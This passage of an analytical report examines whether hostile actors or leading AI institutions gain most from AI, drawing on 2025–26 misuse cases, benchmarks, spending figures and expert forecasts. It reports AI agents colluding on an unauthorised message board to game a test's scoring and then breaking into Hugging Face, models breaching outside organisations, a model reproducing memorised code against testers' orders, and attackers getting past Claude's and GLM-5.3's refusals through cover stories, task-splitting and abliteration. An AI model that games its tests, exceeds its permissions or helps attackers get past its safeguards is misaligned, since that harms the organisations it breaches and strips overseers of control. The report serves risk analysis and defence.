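Claude sometimes refused to help. It declined to conduct covert interrogations for the operator recruiting in Syria. In another Chinese case it refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but when the user rephrased the request, it gave guidance naming ten private citizens for the police to control through means such as coercive questioning. In a third case it complied over many sessions. A ruler can punish a police officer who refuses an order, but the officer might still warn the victims, whereas a user whose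 chatbot refuses can ask again.

These cases don't show how many people the police arrested or silenced as a result, and they leave out surveillance that runs on Chinese models, which is presumably much more common. The cases are good evidence of what one official can now do, but not of how much more repressive any country has become.

### Spying and stealing for the state

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known espionage case. In September 2025 the company detected a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes worked for the Chinese state. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

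The hackers told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing its clients' defences. They broke each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then searched networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it collected. The hackers chose the targets and approved the important steps. In Anthropic's example of an attack, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

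Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hackers' tactical work. That would let one hacker do the work of five or ten if Claude's work were as good as a person's, but it often wasn't. Claude reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the hackers had to check what it told them. The estimate also depends on what counts as a unit of work. Software can make thousands of requests while a person makes one decision, but the decision may matter more.

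Outside experts criticised the report because it named no victims and omitted the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' machines, that other companies would need to check its account. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that such studies were meant to frighten politicians into regulating open models out of existence. Anthropic does have a commercial interest, but it also reported a low success rate and embarrassing errors by Claude, which an advertisement would be unlikely to include.

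Anthropic's 2026 report published technical indicators for many of its cases and described a more elaborate Russian operation. Anthropic links the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. They also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, which let them redirect guests to malicious software. Microsoft had already reported on the hotel method in July 2026, so part of the account doesn't rest on Anthropic's word.

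AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware, then rewrote it until it went undetected. Defenders normally make hackers do more work by recognising their tools and forcing them to build new ones, and automation greatly reduces that work. Rewriting malware helps less against defenders who watch for suspicious behaviour, such as a user suddenly copying an entire mailbox, because stealing data requires similar behaviour however the malware is written.

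Both operations show that states with experienced hackers can use AI to attack more targets at once. This is closer to helping those who are already powerful than to empowering outsiders. Neither operation is evidence that AI favours dictators in particular, since democracies spy too.

North Korea's government is a rare case of an authoritarian ruler that also steals for money, as criminals do. Chainalysis estimated that it stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Most of this came from a single hack of the exchange Bybit in February, which the FBI attributed to North Korea. The country's hackers had already stolen well over $1 billion in 2022, before modern chatbots could have helped them much, so the 2025 total is weak evidence that AI has made them better at stealing.

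There is clearer evidence that North Korea uses AI to get jobs. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Koreans had posed as foreign programmers to get remote jobs at American companies, and had relied on Claude to pass technical interviews and do the work. The regime previously had to train people for years before they could do this convincingly. AI replaces missing skill in this case, although it still takes a state to organise the false identities and collect the wages.

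North Korea's stolen $2 billion would pay for about 20 training runs as expensive as GPT-4's. But the country can't openly buy the chips or hire the researchers, so the money is more useful for weapons it already knows how to make.

### Do dictatorships handicap themselves?

The case against expecting dictators to win is that dictatorship hinders AI development. Censorship limits what models can say and what researchers can discuss. Officials hide bad news from superiors who might punish them. Successful business people may lose their companies or their freedom, as Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, found after he angered the Communist Party. China also depends on foreign technology for the most advanced chips, which American export controls restrict.

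Past autocracies have sometimes overcome such handicaps when rulers badly wanted a technology. Beraja and colleagues cite Soviet aerospace and imperial Germany's chemical industry. They also note that Chinese companies took the top four places in a US government test of facial-recognition accuracy. A ruler who needs a company's products to stay in power has a reason not to ruin the company.

Censorship doesn't seem to severely handicap AI developers either. Kimi K3, whose maker Moonshot works under Chinese censorship, nearly matched the leading American models at locating people in Anthropic's tests. It lagged far behind on tasks with simulated drones, but a ban on discussing topics such as the Tiananmen massacre is unlikely to be the reason. A chip shortage is a more plausible cause, though these tests can't isolate its effect.

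Some of the success of Chinese models may come from copying. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic accuses Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of copying its models. Anthropic competes with these companies, so its accusation needs independent checking. If it is correct, their products are weaker evidence that an autocracy could lead in AI.

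Chinese police and security officials used Claude even though this meant sending the names of their targets to an American company. They may have found it better than Chinese models, or Chinese models, which are trained to avoid forbidden subjects, may have tended to refuse questions about Falun Gong even from the police. Either would suggest a handicap, but we don't know how many other officials were content with a Chinese model.

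Officials' fear of reporting bad news may be the most lasting of these problems. An AI adviser has no career to protect and could in principle tell a ruler what his officials won't. But the Chinese users told Claude to adopt "China's standpoint" and treat critics as hostile. A ruler who gets his information this way will have his own opinions repeated back to him. Central governments also learn from protests where local officials are failing, so a ruler who uses facial recognition to prevent protests loses some of that information.

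These handicaps matter much more for building the strongest AI than for using AI to stay in power. A police force doesn't need a frontier model to read citizens' messages, and last year's open-weight model may be good enough. A dictatorship could fall years behind in the race to superintelligence and still become much harder to overthrow.

### Taking power from inside

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that the most dangerous hostile actor might start out running a mainstream institution. They think a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. They see the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters.

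The argument in *AI-enabled coups* starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the government. These people can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet Union, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

Suppose a plot needs 100 people and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or warning somebody. The chance that all 100 go along with it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance rises to 0.95^5, or about 77 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is invented, and real conspirators choose people they trust and influence one another, but a plot that needs fewer people is still much easier to keep together.

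Davidson and his co-authors consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They give three reasons such AI would make coups easier. First, leaders could make an AI workforce personally loyal to them in a way no human army can be. Second, someone could give an AI a secret loyalty during its development, which might be hard to detect even after governments had deployed the system across the armed forces. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

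*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three forms a coup might take. Plotters could turn existing armed forces against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to remove checks on their power one by one. The last would not require open military force. It would resemble how some elected leaders have already weakened courts and the press, except that the leader would need fewer willing officials.

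AI already does some of the work that rulers used to need people for. Chinese police forces hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition, and one office with a chatbot replaced many teams of analysts. But a coup also needs people or machines to occupy buildings and make arrests. AI's poor results with simulated drones suggest that it is much less able to do this. Analysts and programmers are therefore likely to lose their power to obstruct a plot before soldiers do.

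Replacing people with copies of one model also changes how a plot can fail. Human officers each decide whether to take part, but copies of a model share the same training, so if one will help with a coup, the others probably will too. If the model reliably refuses, the plotters have no workforce. Whoever controls the training therefore has great influence. Davidson and his co-authors want AI systems to refuse to assist coups, auditors to look for secret loyalties, and no small group to have sole access to the strongest AI. Claude's inconsistent refusals in the Chinese surveillance cases show that developers can't yet guarantee that a model will refuse to help with a coup, even when they want it to.

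The argument makes it much harder to separate hostile actors from mainstream institutions, because a hostile actor can work from inside one. If the chief executive of a law-abiding company secretly trained its AI to obey only him, the company would have the same staff, data centres and public image as before, but the outside checks would no longer work. Freedom House's ratings wouldn't help us notice, because they come out once a year and cover countries, not companies.

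Such a coup would partly confirm both views. The winner would have hostile aims, as those who fear dictators predict, but would have won by using an institution's money, compute and organisation. People who expect the best-resourced organisations to dominate the transition period therefore have a particular reason to care who leads them and who can stop those leaders.

One objection is that nobody will be the only one with such AI for long enough to seize power. If several companies and governments have systems of similar strength, the others can expose or resist a plot. This objection is good while rivals are only months apart and a few months don't matter much. It weakens if AI begins to automate AI research, because a few months' lead could then become a large difference in capability. It also fails against a president whose government can order every company in the country to cooperate.

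Another reply is that the plotters might lose control of the AI they use. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who attempt such a coup have to trust AI to seize power for them, and can't easily use other people to keep it under control while it does so. If the AI has aims of its own, they will have given it an excellent opportunity to take over. But the commenter also noted that if the AI took a country and handed it to the person who gave the order, this would be evidence that developers had learned to make AI do what people want.

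## Resources, head start and failures of the leading AI institutions

The four American companies that spend the most on data centres raised their 2026 spending forecasts during the year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how much each expects to spend on buildings, chips and other equipment.

| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
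| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The companies' spending comes to about $2 billion a day. North Korea's hackers stole about that much cryptocurrency in all of 2025. The ransom payments that investigators traced that year would cover about ten hours of the companies' spending, and Aum Shinrikyo's entire fortune would have covered half a day. All the money that Americans reported to the FBI as lost to criminals in 2025 would cover a little over ten days.

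Some of this money is not for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses and all four companies run ordinary online services. But most of the third quarter's spending went on chips and server sites, according to *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, Finance.ua's Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting. Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose AI arm makes the Grok models, is spending another $88 billion this year and plans to put $278 billion into its Colossus data centres in Tennessee in 2027. In September Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation. It draws about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a criminal gang could not pay for or hide a site that size.

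The spending has begun to strain even these companies. In the third quarter of 2025, Google, Meta and Amazon together took in $36.4 billion more cash than they spent. A year later they spent $45.2 billion more than they took in, and the four companies' combined market value fell by nearly $900 billion after investors saw the accounts. The lead therefore depends partly on investors' patience. A crash would slow the leaders, but it would do little to help criminals or terrorists, because the chips would still belong to the companies or their creditors.

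Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in its sample, and China 15 per cent. Even China's share is far more than any gang could obtain. Companies owned 80 per cent of the sample's performance, up from 40 per cent in 2019.

A large advantage in compute also gives a shorter lead than its size suggests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25 calculations to train GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released the following January, took about 5.8 × 10^24, or one-eleventh as many. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, GPT-5 has 150.0 points and Kimi K2.5 has 148.2, a difference well inside the margin of error. An elevenfold reduction in training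 compute in under six months is faster than most estimates of how quickly followers catch up. However, two models are weak evidence of a trend, and Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

### How long the head start lasts

Moonshot also published Kimi K2.5's weights. The time between the release of a leading closed model and the release of an open-weight model of similar ability is the best available measure of how long criminals and terrorists have to wait for that ability.

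In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January. It also measured the gap at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, which suggests a lag about twice as long. The four-month estimate is therefore rough and possibly too low.

A model's hacking ability indicates its danger better than a general score does. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model from five months earlier.

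The lag was longer on The Last Ones, the simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. GLM-5.2 got about as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months in unpublished tests, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

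But AISI had compared open-weight models with closed models from before April 2026. That month, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and it warned that open-weight models might not repeat those jumps so quickly. The first real test of this was GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. In October, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of half a year or more earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a lag of about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

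Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, which is close to the pace AISI estimated for hacking early in 2026. A lag of L months then leaves the closed model able to complete tasks longer by a factor of

2^(L/4)

| Measurement | Lag | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 months | 2.0 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 4–5 months | 2.0–2.4 |
| AISI, The Last Ones | almost 7 months | 3.4 |
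| Barry, hacking | 6–7 months | 2.8–3.4 |
| CAISI, hacking | about 4 months | 2.0 |

If an open-weight model can just manage a task that takes a person eight hours, the best closed model can manage one that takes 16 to 27 hours. That lead is a real advantage in a contest between two hackers. It helps a small hospital less, because an attack that would take a person eight hours might defeat the hospital as thoroughly as one that would take 27. If AI progress speeds up while open models stay the same number of months behind, the leaders' advantage in ability grows, but the hospital gets no extra time to prepare.

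GLM-5.3's results vary widely between tests. Anthropic ran it on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). But in the security company Irregular's test of long attacks on simulated networks, GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. The likeliest explanation is that open-weight models have nearly caught up at single difficult steps but are further behind at stringing many steps together. GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern.

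Irregular's work also gives a reason to distrust some of the high scores. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a separate test in which Irregular planted flaws in public code and asked the model to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, GLM-5.3 had drawn on its memory of the original code. It repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when the testers forbade it. Relying on memory works only for code that was in the training data. It might still help against real targets, since much of the world's software contains public code, but it would be little use against a company's private programs. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so the effect on the measured lag is unclear.

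### Release, theft and copying

Hostile actors can get a model most quickly when its developer publishes it, and they don't have to do anything to make that happen. Z.ai, a commercial company, delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety tests, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor that keeps its own weights private, but Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its attacks.

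Stronger safeguards would probably not have lasted, because people who have the weights can change them. Anthropic's researchers modified GLM-5.3 using "abliteration", a technique that weakens the internal pattern behind a model's refusals, and the modified model could still do most of its normal work.

Several companies can now build such models, and the head start lasts only until the least cautious of them publishes its model's weights. Suppose ten developers could each build a model with a dangerous ability, and each has a 10 per cent chance of publishing the weights within a year. If they decide independently, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will publish.

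Using a published model is cheap. Anthropic gave a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about two known browser flaws, and the model combined them into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of computing, which cost $20.40. But the person was helping to run a security experiment, and a novice might not have known what to ask. In AISI's tests, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A gang could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, although DeepSeek got less far.

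Anyone who wants complete privacy has to run models on their own hardware, which means a longer wait for frontier capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year of their release. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a full year's lag would limit these smaller models to tasks an eighth as long as those the leading models can complete.

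Theft could shorten the leading institutions' head start more than publication does, because a thief might get a model that its developer never meant to release. The best-known loss of weights was a leak of Meta's first LLaMA model, which somebody posted on the message board 4chan about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers in February 2023. The criminal who attacked some 30 AI companies failed to gain access to an unreleased Claude model, let alone copy its weights. Stealing weights from a well-guarded data centre would probably take a state's intelligence service, and a state would also have the machines to run the model.

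Copying a model from its outputs doesn't require a break-in. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then trained the smallest LLaMA model on them, for less than $600 in total. Their model, Alpaca, behaved much like the OpenAI model in short conversations but made more mistakes. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of using the same technique on a far larger scale.

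In distillation, a model can learn only from the answers that a larger model gives, so if the larger model's developer blocks requests for attack code, there is less of that dangerous skill to copy. Britain and the United States jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's later model, and found it well behind the leading American models at writing exploits. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this. If so, safeguards on closed models protect against imitation as well as misuse. GLM-5.3 got better results a short time later, which shows that a company can still acquire the skill by some means.

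### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview's hacking skills would soon appear in other models, so in April it gave the model only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. OpenAI has a comparable programme, Daybreak, and puts safeguards on the hacking abilities that ordinary customers get from GPT-6 Astra. The defenders had about four months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3, a similar model that anyone can download.

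How much it helps to have found ten thousand serious flaws depends on how many there are in total. If the software has 12,000 and attackers search at random, only one in six of the flaws they find will be new to the defenders. If it has 100,000, nine in ten of them will be new. Nobody knows the total. The work is probably more useful than these figures suggest, because attackers who search with similar models will tend to find the same flaws as the defenders. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in disclosed software flaws after Anthropic announced the model. This suggests that people used AI to search on a large scale, though a count of disclosures doesn't show how many users had installed the repairs.

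Security fixes can even help attackers. Mozilla publishes the code for a Firefox security fix before the update reaches the browser's roughly 200 million users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 these fixes and had it work backwards to the flaws. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Just loading a web page let the attacker read the files on a victim's computer and steal saved passwords.

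A defender who finds 10,000 flaws and publishes the repairs slowly may therefore be giving attackers 10,000 hints. Software makers could respond by keeping each fix secret until the update is ready, or by shipping updates within hours. Both cost little compared with building a frontier model, but open-source projects develop their fixes in public, and a rushed update can crash computers, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024.

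In August 2026, leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations signed an open letter on cybersecurity. Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* reports that they thought defenders might have only months to strengthen their systems, and that they named hospitals and public institutions with outdated software as especially vulnerable. They advised organisations to replace ageing systems, fix known flaws, use stronger passwords and logins, and share warnings, which is mostly old advice. The companies with the best models can do little of this work for a hospital that has no security staff.

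### Denying access or preparing for it

These events bear on a dispute about keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out a plan for doing so in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), but Helen Toner doubts that such controls can last. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share her doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They add that the controls put AI in the hands of a few organisations whose failure would then affect everyone. They would rather strengthen defences where attacks do their damage. An email filter, for example, stops a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it.

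Events since April support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how long hackers can be denied capable models. Anthropic withheld its model, but within months Z.ai, a company in another country, published one that nearly matched it on some tests. American rules could not have stopped Z.ai directly, though tighter controls on chips might have slowed it. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open ones, which, unlike closed models, cannot be withdrawn once published.

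Open weights also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls that overstated and says attackers move faster, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. I think Papadatos is right about hospitals. Delangue's point holds for companies like his, which have skilled engineers who can act on the model's output.

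Denial is still useful because without it Glasswing's defenders would have had no head start. Hendrycks and his co-authors have a stronger case in biology. The fastest vaccine programme in history, against COVID-19, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to the first authorisations, so a delay of four to seven months would be too short to prepare a vaccine against a new disease. AISI measured that lag only in hacking and warns against applying it to other abilities. If open-weight models turn out to follow closed ones just as quickly in biology, withholding weights would provide too little time, and governments would have to rely on slower measures they could start now, such as screening DNA orders.

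Chip controls mainly hold back authoritarian states that want to train frontier models. Better network defenses also hinder criminals and terrorists, but they don't protect a dissident whose own government is reading her messages.

### Break-ins without a hostile user

The institutions with the largest resources can also do harm by mistake. In the Hugging Face affair, OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately on a hacking test. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose was to work out how the test was scored.

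Anthropic's models breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems.

An essay in Breakthrough Journal argues that people have read too much into these cases. By its account, OpenAI failed to notice some cheating during training and unintentionally rewarded it, so the agents learned to cheat and cover it up. The company then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing budgets, switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, and put them in a poorly secured test environment. The essay adds that every prominent incident involved models under test rather than models on sale, and it concludes that misuse by people is the more obvious danger. Its two authors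 claim no expertise in AI, but their explanation of the causes fits what is known about the Hugging Face case.

Their account explains the break-ins but doesn't make them much less worrying. A developer has to test its strongest models before it knows what they can do, sometimes with the safeguards off, so the most dangerous moment may come before any customer has access. The test had no safeguards, plenty of compute and a difficult target, much like the conditions that a thief or a government with a stolen model would choose. Large developers also run many tests. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an agent out, a thousand tests would carry the same 63 per cent risk as a thousand terrorist groups with those odds.

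It is not clear whether American companies are unusually careless. The Straits Times reports that Reuters found at least 20 studies of Chinese AI agents deceiving people, hiding failures or trying to get around restrictions, but no evidence that any had independently escaped its operators' control. Chinese developers may have contained their agents better, run weaker agents, or told the public less.

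None of these incidents did as much damage as an ordinary year of ransomware, and none was irreversible. But the agents' break-ins slowed frontier development, at least briefly, which the crimes and terrorist uses documented so far have not done. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. AP reported a second pause in September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said this pause would last until it was confident in additional safeguards. Dario Amodei cited the Hugging Face affair that month when he called on the whole industry to slow down.

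By this measure, institutions' own mistakes have done more to change their plans in 2026 than hostile actors have. How much more depends on how far a pause sets a company back. Two weeks is about an eighth of a four-month lead over open-weight models, and a leading company can lose that much safely. The same pause is riskier against closed rivals that may be only weeks behind, so each company has a reason to resume as soon as it can. By December AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, so the pauses had held OpenAI back by a few months at most.

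## Expert surveys, forecasts and scenario exercises

No large survey seems to have asked experts whether hostile actors or mainstream institutions will decide how the singularity unfolds. Researchers have asked experts which uses of AI worry them and how likely particular disasters are, but most of these questions don't specify who would cause the harm.

### What AI researchers worry about

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 1,345 researchers rated how much concern each of eleven troubling scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. AI Impacts collected answers for the next round in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news account, reports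 the newer results and gives a single range for three of the scenarios. The table shows how many researchers thought each scenario deserved substantial or extreme concern.

| Scenario | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| False information, such as deepfakes | 86% | 83% |
| Manipulation of public opinion | 79% | 77% |
| Dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | 69–72% |
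| Authoritarian rulers controlling their populations | 73% | 69–72% |
| Worse economic inequality | 71% | 69–72% |
| Powerful AI with badly set goals | – | 46% |

Researchers are about as worried about dangerous groups as about authoritarian rulers, and less worried about AI with the wrong goals. This seems to contradict Tim Urban's 2015 report that experts feared careless creators more than malicious ones. But the researchers weren't asked who will decide anything. As Grace and colleagues point out, their answers also don't distinguish scenarios they think likely from those they think disastrous. A researcher might worry about engineered viruses because one attack could kill millions, and about deepfakes because they are already everywhere.

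People will also agree that a listed item deserves concern even when they wouldn't have thought of it themselves. In the 2024 round, researchers gave an average chance of 18 per cent that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year before. But Portfolio reports that when a different survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. The figures for terrorists and dictators might fall just as sharply if the question were open.

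The wording of a survey question can change the answers greatly. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. Only about 10 per cent of the people invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks the sample probably contains too few researchers from frontier companies, which now publish less. The answers also predate the well-documented cases of AI agents doing most of the work in a hack.

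### When experts have to choose

Experts' priorities are clearer when they can choose only a few answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts chose, from 24 risks, the three that concerned them most for the years to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent of experts), power centralisation (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). The first two, which matter most here, each got about twice the 12.5 per cent expected from random choice, but the gap between them is only about nine people.

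These categories don't separate hostile actors from mainstream institutions. An elected government's army also has weapons, and a law-abiding company could centralise power by outcompeting everyone else. The experts also rated competitive dynamics, the pressure on developers to keep up with one another, among the most severe risks.

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how others reasoned and then revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The panel still put five above 10 per cent if cost-effective safeguards were in place, including weapons and cyberattacks and power centralisation.

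However, the study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The financial threshold is much lower than the others. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that online scams and crimes cost Americans $148 billion in 2025, yet the country continued to function. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by this definition is therefore compatible with a very small chance of irreversible harm.

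### What might cause the first disaster

The Forecasting Research Institute puts more specific questions to a regular panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent.

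Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Deliberate weaponisation by people ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. This ranking is limited evidence against the view that hostile actors will do the most harm, because a cyberattack usually has a human attacker and the forecasters may have counted criminals and hostile states under that heading. It is better evidence about terrorists, because a single bombing could pass the threshold of fifty deaths and forecasters still didn't put deliberate weaponisation near the top.

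The panel's median expert expects losses from crime to grow more slowly than they have recently, even in the rapid scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, the median forecast is that losses reported to the FBI will rise from $20.9 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2031, which implies average growth of 22 per cent a year. If AI progresses slowly, the forecast is $46 billion, or 14 per cent a year. Losses grew by 26 per cent in 2025, and at that rate they would pass $80 billion by 2031. Some forecasters expected much worse, because they thought AI favours attackers and many victims rely on outdated systems.

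The panel was more worried about politics. China and Russia are the only authoritarian states among the ten largest economies, according to the Economist Intelligence Unit's index of democracy. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees about a 25 per cent chance that two of the other eight will have become authoritarian by 2040. In the same scenario, the median expert gives only a 5 per cent chance by 2050 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population. *AI-enabled coups* argues that a hostile actor might begin as the head of an elected government, and the forecast is consistent with that. But the experts were predicting index scores in a world with very rapid AI progress, which might differ from ours in many other ways. Their forecast doesn't imply that AI would cause the change, let alone that anyone would use it to seize power.

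### The yearly risk of an epidemic

The most detailed forecasts concern biological weapons. For an earlier study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. It asked them to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and how that chance would change if AI had certain abilities and if companies and governments took certain precautions. The second column below gives the specialists' median answers, and the third gives the equivalent risk over ten years if the annual risk stayed the same.

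| Assumption | Yearly risk | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems on a test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

The safeguards were measures to stop people from tricking models into answering dangerous requests, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. The institute's summary also mentions keeping the weights of frontier models private. If the specialists are right, precautions could remove most of the extra risk. But keeping weights private works only if every frontier developer does it.

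The median risk estimate is slightly lower for a world in which half of all non-experts can make a live virus than for one in which a model does well on a test, although the first ought to be much more dangerous. The difference is small, and respondents may have thought influenza a poor weapon, but it still suggests that the exact figures deserve little weight.

The specialists greatly overestimated how long AI would take to reach the level in the second row. Most thought it would not match the top virologists on this test until after 2030. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME, and in April 2025 researchers reported that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it. TIME concluded that human-caused pandemics might now be five times more likely than a year before.

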